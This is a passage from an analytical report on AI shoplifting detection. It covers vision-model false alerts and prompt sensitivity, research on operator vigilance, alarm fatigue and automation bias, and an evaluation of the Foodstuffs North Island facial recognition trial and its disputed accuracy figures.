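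Yagersew's figures allow an estimate of daily false alerts. A preliminary filter sends the model only clips of people who have stayed in view for at least three seconds and have, for example, moved a hand towards the body. Yagersew expects 10 to 60 such clips an hour from a shop with four cameras that runs the system for 12 hours a day. If 7% of them produced false alerts, staff would get 9 to 52 false alerts a day, or 2 to 13 per camera. A small shop could probably review the lower number. The true number could be higher, however, because the filter selects honest shoppers whose movements resemble theft.

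Results varied much more on real footage. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) ran four smaller models on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos that includes 50 of shoplifting. They took one frame per second and asked each model whether the frame showed the crime in question. On the shoplifting videos, InstructBLIP answered yes for 97% of frames and Qwen2.5-VL for 10%.

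The researchers then labelled 5,909 frames from all 13 types of crime in the collection by hand:

| Model | Share of crime frames flagged | Share of other frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

The models that caught more crime frames did so largely by flagging more frames overall. Qwen2.5-VL, the most selective model, flagged at least one frame in 71% of the shoplifting videos. But those videos average about 216 sampled frames each, and a single flagged frame might not show the theft.

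Qwen2.5-VL's false positive rate also depended heavily on the footage. The model flagged 6% of the crime-free frames in videos that contained a crime, but only 0.07% of frames in 50 entirely normal videos. Frames from just before or after a crime presumably look more like crime. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a very low false positive rate by testing on empty aisles and people walking past, but that rate would be of little use for predicting alerts at a busy shelf.

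### Do the models judge consistently?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer about the same scene. Cavasin and colleagues worded each question in three ways meant to express the same need. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, it gave an uncertain answer for 80% of frames. Its recall was 17% with that wording and averaged 41% across all three.

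Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found the same sensitivity in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from Google. They showed it clips of one to three seconds and asked whether anything abnormal was happening. With a plain, human-written instruction, it caught at most 5% of the abnormal clips in ShanghaiTech, a standard surveillance collection, although nearly all the clips it flagged were abnormal. Adding a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, raised the share it caught to as much as 36%.

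The researchers also had chatbots write several versions of the instruction with the same meaning. Two versions from the same chatbot listed the same events and differed only in how much detail they gave. The medium-length one caught 53% of abnormal three-second clips, and the longest caught 9%. A shop or vendor could accidentally cause a change that large while trying to make an instruction clearer.

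The most direct test of whether models treat similar scenes alike is an older study by Jain and colleagues (2024), *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real videos from Amazon Ring home cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. The models judged videos of similar activities inconsistently, and sometimes recommended calling the police after finding no crime.

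The review *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints one of these cases. GPT-4 answered the first question by saying that the person at the door was simply standing there and reading some papers. It answered the second by saying that the police should come, because the person was lingering suspiciously and might be stealing mail. Human annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. If a model used in a shop were inconsistent in this way, the wording of an alert could make a reviewer more suspicious even when the model's own description of the scene was innocent.

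Measures meant to protect privacy or improve accuracy can increase false positives. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, tested four small models on videos of fights and ordinary scenes. Blurring faces to protect privacy lowered every model's accuracy and raised false positive rates by 2 to 10.5 percentage points. In a separate test on UCF-Crime, giving the models worked examples improved average accuracy but tended to produce more false positives. The researchers considered the models promising for simple tasks such as detecting fights, but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without a person involved.

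Many of these models are small, and some were already years old when researchers tested them, so newer ones may well score higher. But a higher average score would not prove that a model is consistent. A shop can check consistency by giving the model the same clips with several wordings of the same instruction and counting how often the answer changes.

### What recorded video leaves out

Tests on recorded video end when the model raises an alert, and nobody has to judge that alert while serving a customer. In the RetailS study, two people cross-checked the labels and could replay a scene as often as they needed. Cavasin and colleagues intend a human operator to review the frames their system flags, and they report that Qwen2.5-VL saves 85% of inspection time. But that figure compares the model's computing time with the length of the videos and doesn't include the time an operator would spend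 reviewing the flagged frames.

The tests also don't measure what staff do after an alert. When Yao and colleagues processed six video streams at once, the end-to-end delay was about 20 seconds. A shopper can walk out of view in that time, but a frame score does not penalize late detection.

The 53 real incidents in RetailS came from the shop's security team, so they are all thefts that somebody noticed. A detector may have higher recall on these than on thefts skilful enough to go unnoticed.

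Finally, shoppers have no chance to explain themselves in these tests. The people who labelled PoseLift marked frames as shoplifting when they saw someone put goods into a pocket or bag or hide them under clothing, and the skeleton data doesn't show whether that person paid. To test the alerts together with human review, researchers would have to send alerts to staff during opening hours, record what the staff decided, and check whether each flagged shopper paid for the item.

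## Experiments on people who watch screens and judge alerts

People who work with surveillance cameras use the word "fatigue" for two problems. The first, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement, is that a guard who has watched a quiet screen for an hour may miss a theft because his attention has drifted. The second, usually called alarm fatigue, is that a guard who has already received forty false alerts on his phone that day may notice the next alert and ignore it. Theft detection software should reduce the harm from drifting attention, because nobody has to watch all day, but its false alerts can cause alarm fatigue.

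### How long people can watch a screen

During the Second World War, British radar observers hunting submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on, although they had every reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance*, a review by See (2014) for the American research laboratory Sandia, describes his experiment. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, for two hours. Now and then the pointer moved twice as far as usual, and they had to press a key. Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more slowly.

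In experiments like Mackworth's, See writes, the decline in detection is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Sales material for camera software often claims, probably based on such experiments, that operators stop being effective after about 20 minutes, but "complete" only means that most of the fall is over. Someone whose detection rate drops from 90% to 75% and stays there has been through a complete decline and still catches most targets.

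Most vigilance experiments also used students and simple signals. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 full-time camera operators and 31 novices on a task closer to real work. Participants watched a 90-minute video based on security footage from heavy industry and reported four kinds of target behaviour. They detected half the targets on average and raised many false alarms.

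Donald's thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, gives detailed figures for the operators. They found an average of 10 of the 18 targets, or 55%, with individual totals from 4 to 17. If the whole group found 50%, the novices must have found roughly 43%. The operators also reported an average of 16 events that were not targets, so only about 39% of their reports were correct. These figures probably overstate how well operators perform in general, because Donald left out about 25 operators, mainly for raising too many false alarms.

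The operators as a group did not get steadily worse. They found an average of 3.5 targets in the first half-hour, 2.9 in the second and 3.6 in the third, and differences that small could be due to chance. Participants could see the time on their monitors, so Donald suggests that their attention may have dipped and then recovered as they made an effort near the end. For an operator in the middle of a 12-hour shift, the end is still hours away.

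The results differed by the kind of work the operators did. Thirteen were generalists, who mostly responded to alarms and looked for large movements, such as someone crawling under a fence. The other 29 were specialists, who searched the pictures themselves for small, quick movements. Novices and generalists detected less as the video went on, while specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved. The 20-minute claim is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may apply to some people.

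It is not clear why the specialists did better. They had an average of 5.9 years' experience against the generalists' 2.8, more of them had trained in surveillance skills, and the video resembled their own work. Any of these could explain the result, as could the kind of person employers choose for specialist jobs. The comparison matters for shops because an employee who looks at the screen only when the software sends an alert has a job much like the generalists'. That employee may be a poor substitute when the software breaks down, and is unlikely to notice much that the software misses.

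The low initial detection rate seems a bigger problem than its later decline. If the 18 targets were spread evenly over the video, operators missed about two in five during the first half-hour, when they were fresh. Replacing operators every 20 minutes would not have prevented most of those misses.

In *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, Donald and Donald (2015) used data from the same 73 people to look for behaviour suggesting that someone had stopped paying attention. Almost a quarter disengaged during the first half-hour, while a third showed no sign of disengaging in the 90 minutes. Most drifted in and out of attention. People who disengaged detected fewer targets, but this doesn't prove that the disengagement came first, since someone who is bad at a task may lose interest in it.

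*See no evil*, a review of the mental demands of surveillance by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, describes two competing theories of why attention falls. In the first, concentrating uses up a limited capacity, so a tired observer becomes less able to see the target. In the second, the observer can still see it but becomes less willing to make the effort, and saves energy for something more rewarding. The recovery in the last half-hour of Donald's video, if it was real, fits the second theory slightly better. Both theories predict that attention will suffer in a job where almost nothing happens. The review cites a set of control-room observations in which staff watched 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks and detected no incidents.

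### What experienced operators do differently

A reviewer who opens an alert needs to judge a short piece of video well, rather than stay attentive for 90 minutes. An eye-tracking study gives some idea of how professionals do this. According to the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, operators from Manchester City Council's control room and a group of untrained people watched 80 one-minute clips of places such as car parks, an underpass and a nightclub entrance. They moved a joystick to show how suspicious the scene looked at each moment.

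The operators looked at the relevant part of the scene sooner than the untrained group, but took slightly longer to call it suspicious. They seemed to wait about two seconds while they took in more of the scene. The researchers think this wait may be a deliberate way to avoid false alarms. If so, a shop that judges its reviewers on speed could discourage one of the few habits that distinguish professionals from beginners.

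The operators also agreed with each other more about ambiguous footage. This doesn't show that their judgments were accurate, because people who do the same job may share the same mistaken ideas. Hodgetts and colleagues cite observations in control rooms where operators often singled out young men, particularly those in hooded tops or baseball caps.

Other comparisons have found no advantage for professionals. Peng et al. (2024) describe an experiment by Grant and Williams in which 12 operators and 12 novices watched 15-second clips and predicted whether antisocial behaviour would follow. Neither group did better than chance. Troscianko and colleagues also found no difference between 50 professional observers and 50 novices in judging harmful intent. Their result is stronger evidence than that of the 24-person experiment, which could easily have missed a modest advantage.

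These results are compatible if experience mainly teaches people where to look. That should help a reviewer decide whether a shopper put a bottle in a coat, but an experienced guard may be little better than a new cashier at judging whether the shopper means to pay for it.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they see one picture at a time and only have to answer yes or no. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It depends on how often targets appear, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching. A guard on a long, quiet shift may experience both effects.

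Speed, Wooy and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, reported an experiment at Sandia in which 58 people looked for a perfect letter T among letter Ls. Each person saw 1,000 displays, for up to seven seconds each. Depending on the group, 500, 100, 10 or 1 of the displays contained a perfect T, and the last display always did. In the group with a single perfect T, 1 of 14 people found it.

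That result is imprecise, because 1 out of 14 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from below 1% to about 34%. Something else also went wrong on the last display, because nobody in the group with 100 targets found the one there, and the researchers could not explain why. The task was hard for everyone. Even people who had a target in half their displays found only about half of the targets. Few people reported targets that were not there, so the main tendency was to answer "no target".

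A later Sandia experiment, reported in *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), came closer to the job of checking alerts. Participants checked alarms from a simulated fence around a secure site. They could watch video from the five seconds before and after each alarm, along with a live view and a map of the site. Birds, other animals or weather caused the false alarms. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only 12 people from Sandia's general staff, and the attackers proved too easy to spot. The experiment is therefore little help in estimating how many real attacks a reviewer would miss. Participants still leaned towards "no threat", as expected.

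Software can weaken the low-prevalence effect by removing most of the innocent scenes. In the earlier example shop, thefts make up 1% of all visits but 14% of flagged visits. If thefts made up only 0.2% of all visits, they would make up only 3% of flagged visits, and the reviewer would again be looking for something rare.

A tendency to say "no" is not always bad. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, distinguishes between a person's ability to tell real events from harmless ones and the amount of evidence they require before saying "yes". The theory calls the ability sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The reviewer in the earlier example, who passed 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, has a d′ of about 2.6.

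Suppose that after weeks of mostly false alerts, the same reviewer demands more evidence and passes only half of the true alerts. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the share of false alerts the reviewer passes falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The reviewer then passes 8 of the day's 16 true alerts and an average of about 0.5 of its 99 false alerts. Precision after review rises from 59% to about 94%, with no improvement in the reviewer's skill. But the shop now acts on 8 of the day's 20 thefts instead of about 14.

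This reluctant reviewer may be better than the eager one for a shop that accuses people based on alerts, because the earlier cost example required a probability of about 95% before an accusation was worthwhile. If the shop only sends someone over to offer help, the same reluctance wastes most of the software's value. Strictness also doesn't help with clips that look exactly like theft.

Some misses may be due to lack of effort. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had people search for a tool among other objects, once while being filmed and once without a camera. They missed fewer targets when they were filmed. Being filmed should not restore a lost ability to see targets, so at least part of the low-prevalence effect in that task probably came from how carefully people chose to look.

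### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, gives the standard terms for two separate ways a person can respond to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert comes, as when a shopkeeper looks at the phone each time it buzzes. Reliance is the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert comes, as when a shopkeeper turns away from the screen because the phone is quiet.

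In principle, false alerts should reduce compliance, because they make an alert weaker evidence of theft, while misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If people responded this way, a shop could choose its alert threshold by deciding which response it cared about more.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether they do. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 30-second test trials.

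Some students had no help, and the rest had an aid that gave spoken warnings. One version of the aid was perfect. Another caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms. A third never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect versions were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Failures that triggered an alert | Correct alerts | Average response time | Sensitivity (d′) |
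|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid. For someone with no bias towards yes or no, a fall in d′ from 3.03 to 2.04 would mean going from about 94% correct answers to 85%. Students with the aid took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge before believing the voice. Unaided students noticed comparable failures in an average of 0.91 seconds.

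The false alarms also made the students rely less on the aid when it gave no alarm. This aid never missed a failure, so until an alarm came, the students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. They didn't, and even before any alarm in a trial, their joystick errors were larger than those of the unaided students. The aid that missed four failures in five did less harm overall, and students responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

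Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People may conclude from false alarms that the whole system is unreliable, because false alarms are obvious and annoying while misses may go unnoticed. The false-alarm-prone aid also interrupted the students far more often than the other aids did. Under either explanation, false alerts in a shop can make staff worse at unrelated tasks, such as serving customers at the till.

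Each group had only eight students, and the misses and false alarms were far more frequent than any designer would choose. The students could also watch the gauge continuously. A shopkeeper with four camera views and a queue of customers is much less likely to do well without help, so a poor aid might still be better than none.

### When false alerts do less harm

An experiment with actual video gave a more favourable result for sensitive software. *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos* (Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues, 2015) simulated alerts that marked events on the screen. In one condition, the alerts marked every real event but also produced many false alarms. In another, they marked 70% of events and produced fewer false alarms. A third condition had no alerts. Each participant did all three, in sessions on three separate days.

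People were more likely to respond to an event when an alert marked it. In the first session, however, they responded to alerts almost by reflex, and the alerts almost doubled the number of false alarms people made themselves. By the later sessions they had learned to discount false alerts, and their own false alarms fell just as sharply. After this practice, their responses were most precise with the alerts that marked everything.

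The students in Dixon's experiment did worse with an aid that caught everything but gave many false alerts, while Rogowitz's participants eventually did best with alerts of that kind. The most likely reason is that false alerts disrupted Dixon's students more. Rogowitz's participants were already watching the video, so checking a mark took only a glance, but Dixon's students had to leave a joystick that drifted as soon as they neglected it. A threshold that suits a remote review centre, where reviewers have no other duties, could therefore be wrong for a corner shop where the cashier also receives the alerts.

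Experiments on other kinds of alerts suggest that an aid must be fairly accurate to help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgments, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. The psychologist Joel Warm reached a similar view from experiments on cues that told people when to expect a signal. He warned in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) that an unreliable cueing system may bring no real benefit and still take up a good deal of the observer's attention.

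A shop cannot use those percentages as a purchasing standard. In such experiments, reliability means the share of all judgments that are right, including the judgment that nothing happened. Out of 2,000 visits, the software in the example shop correctly flags 16 thefts and correctly ignores 1,881 honest visits. That makes it 95% reliable, while software that never sent an alert would be 99% reliable, and 86% of the alerts it sends are false.

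People can also underuse a good aid. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that displayed its confidence level and had a d′ of 3, equivalent to about 93% correct with no bias toward either answer. They combined its judgments with their own so inefficiently that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies he modelled. Pairs of people combined each other's judgments much more efficiently. Bartlett and McCarley add that the habit of underusing an aid becomes more appropriate as the aid gets worse, because people should give a bad aid little weight.

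This is a reason to be careful with the term "alarm fatigue". If 14% of alerts are true, a shopkeeper is right to doubt each one. The harm comes when reviewers dismiss alerts without opening the clips, which effectively switches the system off. A shop can't tell these reviewers from those who do their job by opening every clip and rejecting most of them if it only counts dismissed alerts, so it would need to record whether anyone played the clip and for how long.

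### Accepting the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the opposite danger. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, defines it as following a system's wrong advice. The paper distinguishes this from complacency, which is overlooking a problem when the system fails to give advice. The experiment looked at the first failure after a long series of correct results, when people had good reason to trust the system.

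Dixon's experiment gives a rough measure of how often people accept false alerts. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, even though they had been told to expect false alarms and could check the gauge. A reviewer with those rates in the example shop would confirm alerts about roughly 15 thieves and 35 honest shoppers a day. Precision after review would be 30%, about half the 59% in the earlier calculation. Reading a gauge is very different from judging a clip, and a reviewer would probably be stricter if most alerts were false. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a person will reject nine false alerts in ten.

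Automation bias could become more serious as theft detection improves. Today a reviewer in the example shop sees about six false alerts for every true one, which is a constant reminder to check. If better software raised precision to 95%, the reviewer would see 19 true alerts for every false one. Checking would seem pointless by the time a false alert arrived, and the reviewer might examine an honest shopper's clip less carefully than with worse software. Better software would probably still be an improvement because it would flag far fewer honest shoppers, but the human check would contribute less to safety than it appeared to.

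Complacency about missed thefts is harder to prevent, because the software is nearly always correct when it raises no alert. On a typical day in the example shop, it raises no alert for 1,885 visits, and only 4 of those involve a theft. Silence is therefore correct 99.8% of the time, compared with 99% for software that detected nothing. A shopkeeper could work with either system for months and feel equally comfortable looking away. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) give the failure to react as a typical example of apparent over-reliance on automation. In a shop, the over-reliance might never become apparent, because nobody learns of the missed theft until a stock count.

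### Checking a face match

A reviewer who checks a watchlist alert has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. None of the experiments above tested this, so their error rates can't be applied to this task, though some of the same mechanisms should still apply.

As with concealment clips, the software has already removed the easy cases, so the false matches that reach the reviewer probably show people who look alike, at least in those two pictures. A shop might have 2,000 visitors a day, 2 of them on its watchlist. If the software recognises both and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, about half of its alerts are false. A reviewer who rejected 90% of random pairs of strangers might reject a much smaller share of these false matches.

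Everyone on the list is already under suspicion, so a guard who glances at a match may think of the shopper as a thief before deciding whether she is the right person. The till record may clear an honest customer after a concealment alert, but it can't clear one who has been wrongly matched to the list, because paying for her shopping doesn't show that she is someone else.

A watchlist alert can come at the door, so it leaves a guard more time to check than a concealment alert does. The guard could use that time to compare the stored image with another camera view. Automation bias would make the guard less likely to do this, particularly if earlier matches had all been right.

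### From the laboratory to a shop

The experiments used students, camera professionals and laboratory staff, and nearly all of them knew they were being tested. Shop staff who receive theft alerts differ from all these groups because checking alerts is a small part of their job.

One laboratory task came close to the situation of a cashier who has to check alerts while serving customers. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, researchers gave 108 people half an hour of training in recognising threats and then had them watch video from inside buildings for two hours. Ten camera views took turns on a screen divided into four. Threats were rare, and the participants spent most of their time counting and sorting the hats that people in the video were wearing. The researchers concluded that seeing simulated threats more often would help people notice real ones, which might also work in shops.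 But the participants did both tasks on the same screen, while a cashier has to turn away from the customer to look at an alert.

Interruptions can slow operators down even after they end. Hodgetts and colleagues note that after a 20-second phone call, an operator needs time to work out what changed on the screens during the call. In a simulated military surveillance task, people made decisions more slowly after an interruption, and the effect lasted longer when they were busy. But some research suggests that a short break from a monotonous task restores attention, so an occasional customer might help a bored guard, though probably not a cashier with a queue.

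Alerts can also pile up. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, in *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization*, built a mathematical model of a security system and found that even a low rate of false or nuisance alarms could create queues that slowed operators down. They tested no people. In a shop, for example, 115 alerts in a ten-hour day would mean one about every five minutes. If they arrive at random, there is a 44% chance that at least one comes in while a cashier spends three minutes with a customer. A three-minute delay may be long enough for a shopper on a ten-minute visit to leave. The paper on *Hotspot*, a display for surveillance video, describes a similar danger in control rooms, where unreliable detections can distract operators and make them miss important events.

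The direction of the laboratory effects is more likely to hold in a shop than their size. Many tests of rare targets, including Miyazaki's and the first Sandia study, used still displays. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, point out that real surveillance involves continuously watching moving scenes. Movement might draw a reviewer's eye to a theft, or other shoppers' movements might hide it.

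Dixon's students also had less at stake than shop staff do. They earned $9 an hour plus a performance bonus, so a mistake could cost them a little money. A shopkeeper who acts on an alert may humiliate a regular customer if it is false, or get hit if it is true. These risks should make shop staff slower to act than the students were, and more inclined to decide that the clip shows nothing.

Shop staff also get less feedback on their decisions than the students in Dixon's experiment, who saw the screen flash green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. A shopkeeper who approaches a customer may find out that the alert was false, but one who dismisses an alert usually doesn't find out whether it was correct, even if the customer has just stolen something. Staff therefore mostly hear about the mistakes they made by trusting the software. Over time this could teach them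 to dismiss more alerts than they should, and in a shop where most alerts are false, nothing in their ordinary work would correct the habit.

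## Trials and company figures from shops

Figures from working shops reflect real conditions better than experiments do, but most describe theft rather than alerts. A retailer may report that incidents fell after it installed the software without saying how many honest customers the software flagged. The value of such a claim depends on who measured the drop, what they compared it with, and whether they counted false alerts.

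A trial of watchlist matching in New Zealand supermarkets is unusually informative because it had control stores, an outside evaluator and a regulator that examined the results.

### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative with more than 300 stores, ran facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. Foodstuffs paid the analytics firm Scarlatti to evaluate the results. A similar number of stores without the technology served as controls, and stores logged incidents in Auror, a crime-reporting system, according to Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing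 Success*.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* describes the rules of a supermarket trial of facial recognition technology (FRT). The watchlist was for people who had done serious harm, particularly violent offenders. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable, and stores did not share their lists. Two trained employees had to verify each match. The trial is therefore better evidence about how staff handle alerts than about petty theft.

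The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, a total that counts the same people many times. The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%. According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, a press release about Scarlatti's evaluation, staff approached the person after about half of the alerts, which makes roughly 870 approaches.

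An average store in the trial received 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days, while the example shop in the earlier calculation received 115 a day. A supermarket can easily find two people to check one face every three days, and they have little reason to develop alarm fatigue. Having two people check each alert would be far harder with behaviour detection in a busy shop, so the trial's results for human checking may not apply there.

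### How well the two-person check worked

The Commissioner's summary figures do not show what happened to the 534 alerts that staff did not confirm. Some were presumably false matches that staff rejected. In other cases, the person may have left before anyone looked, or staff may have failed to complete the record.

How well the check worked depends heavily on how many of the 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches. Scarlatti found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person. If all 534 were false, staff stopped 534 of 543 false matches, or 98%, which is much better than the 90% in the earlier example. If only 50 were false, staff stopped 50 of 59, or 85%.

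The number of known mistakes also grew as more people looked for them. Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification when the trial ended, plus four customers whose identity staff established only after speaking to them. Mary Sagen, a critic of the technology, reviewed the Commissioner's full report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties. Sagen counted more mistakes and also listed 104 cases in which the store's notes were unclear.

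| Date | Source of the count | Alerts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Foodstuffs North Island | 1,747 | 1, plus 4 identities settled by talking to the customer |
| December 2024 | Scarlatti, according to Foodstuffs North Island | 1,742 | 9 wrong people approached |
| June 2025 | Commissioner's report, according to Sagen | 1,736 | Up to 13 failed checks, plus 104 unclear records |

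Sagen adds the last two figures to get 117 potential failures. That is a fair upper limit, but an incomplete note is not evidence that staff had the wrong person. In 31 of the unclear cases, staff approached someone, but the notes did not establish whether the match was right. If all 31 people were innocent, as well as all 13 from the failed checks, about 5% of approaches were wrong. If the other 73 unclear cases were also wrongful approaches, the figure would be about 13%. If only nine approaches were mistakes, it would be 1%.

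Foodstuffs claimed to have "gotten it right over 98% of the time". This roughly fits the share of approaches that were not known to be wrong, so it measures the software and the staff together. Based only on confirmed matches, the precision of the software alone would be 69%, although it could be higher if staff failed to follow up some correct alerts.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrongful approaches to a failure in the human process. Staff should have caught the mistakes, but the mistakes began when the software matched the wrong faces. Sagen reports that the Commissioner also said poor watchlist images, which Foodstuffs should have checked before the trial began, contributed to one serious misidentification. A reviewer who compares a customer with a blurred photograph may follow the procedure correctly and still misidentify the customer.

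During the trial, Foodstuffs changed its match threshold, image quality rules, staff training and the way staff checked alerts. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, these changes followed two harmful misidentifications, and no more were reported afterwards. That is encouraging, but the company changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which helped. A few months without a harmful misidentification could also be luck, because they were so rare.

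The threshold rose from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner's office described this number as the likelihood that the images match, and Foodstuffs calls it an accuracy level. Either description could mislead a reviewer, because someone who reads the score as a probability is likely to trust a match too much. If a 90% score meant a 90% chance of being right, staff should have been able to confirm at least nine alerts in ten, but they confirmed seven. Unfinished records could explain part of the gap. Bunnings, a hardware chain, described the 93% setting for its own trial in the same way, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*.

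The higher threshold probably also caused the system to miss more people on the watchlist, but the alert count and the confirmed matches don't measure this. A store could estimate how many people the system misses by adding a few volunteers to its list and having them shop there in ordinary clothes.

Staff can make more wrongful approaches overall even if they become better at recognising people. According to Sagen, the Commissioner's report includes the evaluator's judgement that facial recognition most likely increased the chance of a false approach, because staff approached more people. A guard who relies on memory may be wrong in a larger share of approaches but approach far fewer customers.

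### The estimated effect on crime

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents of assault, abuse and disorderly conduct. The estimate compares the trial stores with what would probably have happened there without the technology, so it does not mean that crime fell by 16%. Recorded retail crime across all the company's stores was 41% higher in the third quarter of 2024 than a year before.

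That comparison became harder to make as the trial went on. Sagen reports that the control stores lost interest and sent in poorer data, and that the study became a non-random comparison of changes over time. If control stores stopped logging incidents, they would appear to have less crime, which would make facial recognition look less effective than it was. These problems therefore do not show that Scarlatti exaggerated the benefit, but they do make the 16% figure depend more on the evaluator's assumptions than if both groups had kept good records.

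Poor logging may have made the technology look better on another measure. Foodstuffs claimed that trial stores became about 40% better than control stores at recognising people they had banned, according to Supermarket News' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends*. Only recorded recognitions count, so if staff in the control stores recognised banned customers but stopped recording it, the trial stores would look better for that reason alone.

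The trial stores also seem to have had unusually many incidents. The company later put the number of incidents avoided at about 115. If that was 16% of the total, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 720, or 29 each. In 2025, the average store across the whole group recorded about 14 harmful events in seven months, using a broader definition. Stores with exceptionally bad records often improve without any new measures, so the comparison needed control stores with equally bad records.

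Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* challenged the company's first estimate of 130 incidents avoided. Consumer NZ pointed out that this equalled the total reported across 320 stores in an earlier six-month period. The two figures almost certainly used different definitions, because Scarlatti's estimate implies hundreds of incidents in the trial stores alone. But it is very hard for outsiders to check a claimed reduction when a company changes what it counts.

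Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders, and the rest to offenders being deterred from coming back. If the later figure of 115 prevented incidents is used, staff would have prevented about one serious incident for every 15 approaches. The whole system would have prevented between 9 and 13 serious incidents for each person wrongly approached, depending on whether there were 13 mistakes or 9. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent an assault, but it seems much harder to justify for the theft of a bottle of wine.

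The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act and had reduced harmful behaviour. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) still advised "a degree of caution". Developers had not trained the technology on the New Zealand population, so it might make more mistakes with Māori and Pacific people. The office treated human checks as a necessary safeguard against that risk. Sagen says the stores' records were too poor to establish the ethnicity of misidentified people, so the trial cannot show whether the checks worked equally well across ethnic groups.

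Foodstuffs kept the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's estimates up to the beginning of July 2026, which are reductions of 13% in serious harmful behaviour, 23% in shoplifting and 31% in breaches of bans. The threshold is now 93%, two people still check each match, and people who steal high-value items can go on the watchlist.

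The total number of serious incidents avoided had reached 369. That implies about 16 a month during the trial and about 12 a month afterwards. Offenders may have become less afraid of the cameras, the first estimate may have been too high, or the difference may be due to chance.

The 23% reduction in shoplifting is the most relevant figure for theft detection, and its size is plausible. Repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded crime in the stores with facial recognition, so a watchlist that stopped all of them could hardly reduce crime by more than 58%. To reduce shoplifting by 23%, the watchlist would have to prevent about two-fifths of the repeat offenders' share. However, the 23% is an estimate of theft and comes without a count of false alerts for the later period.

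### French claims about behaviour detection

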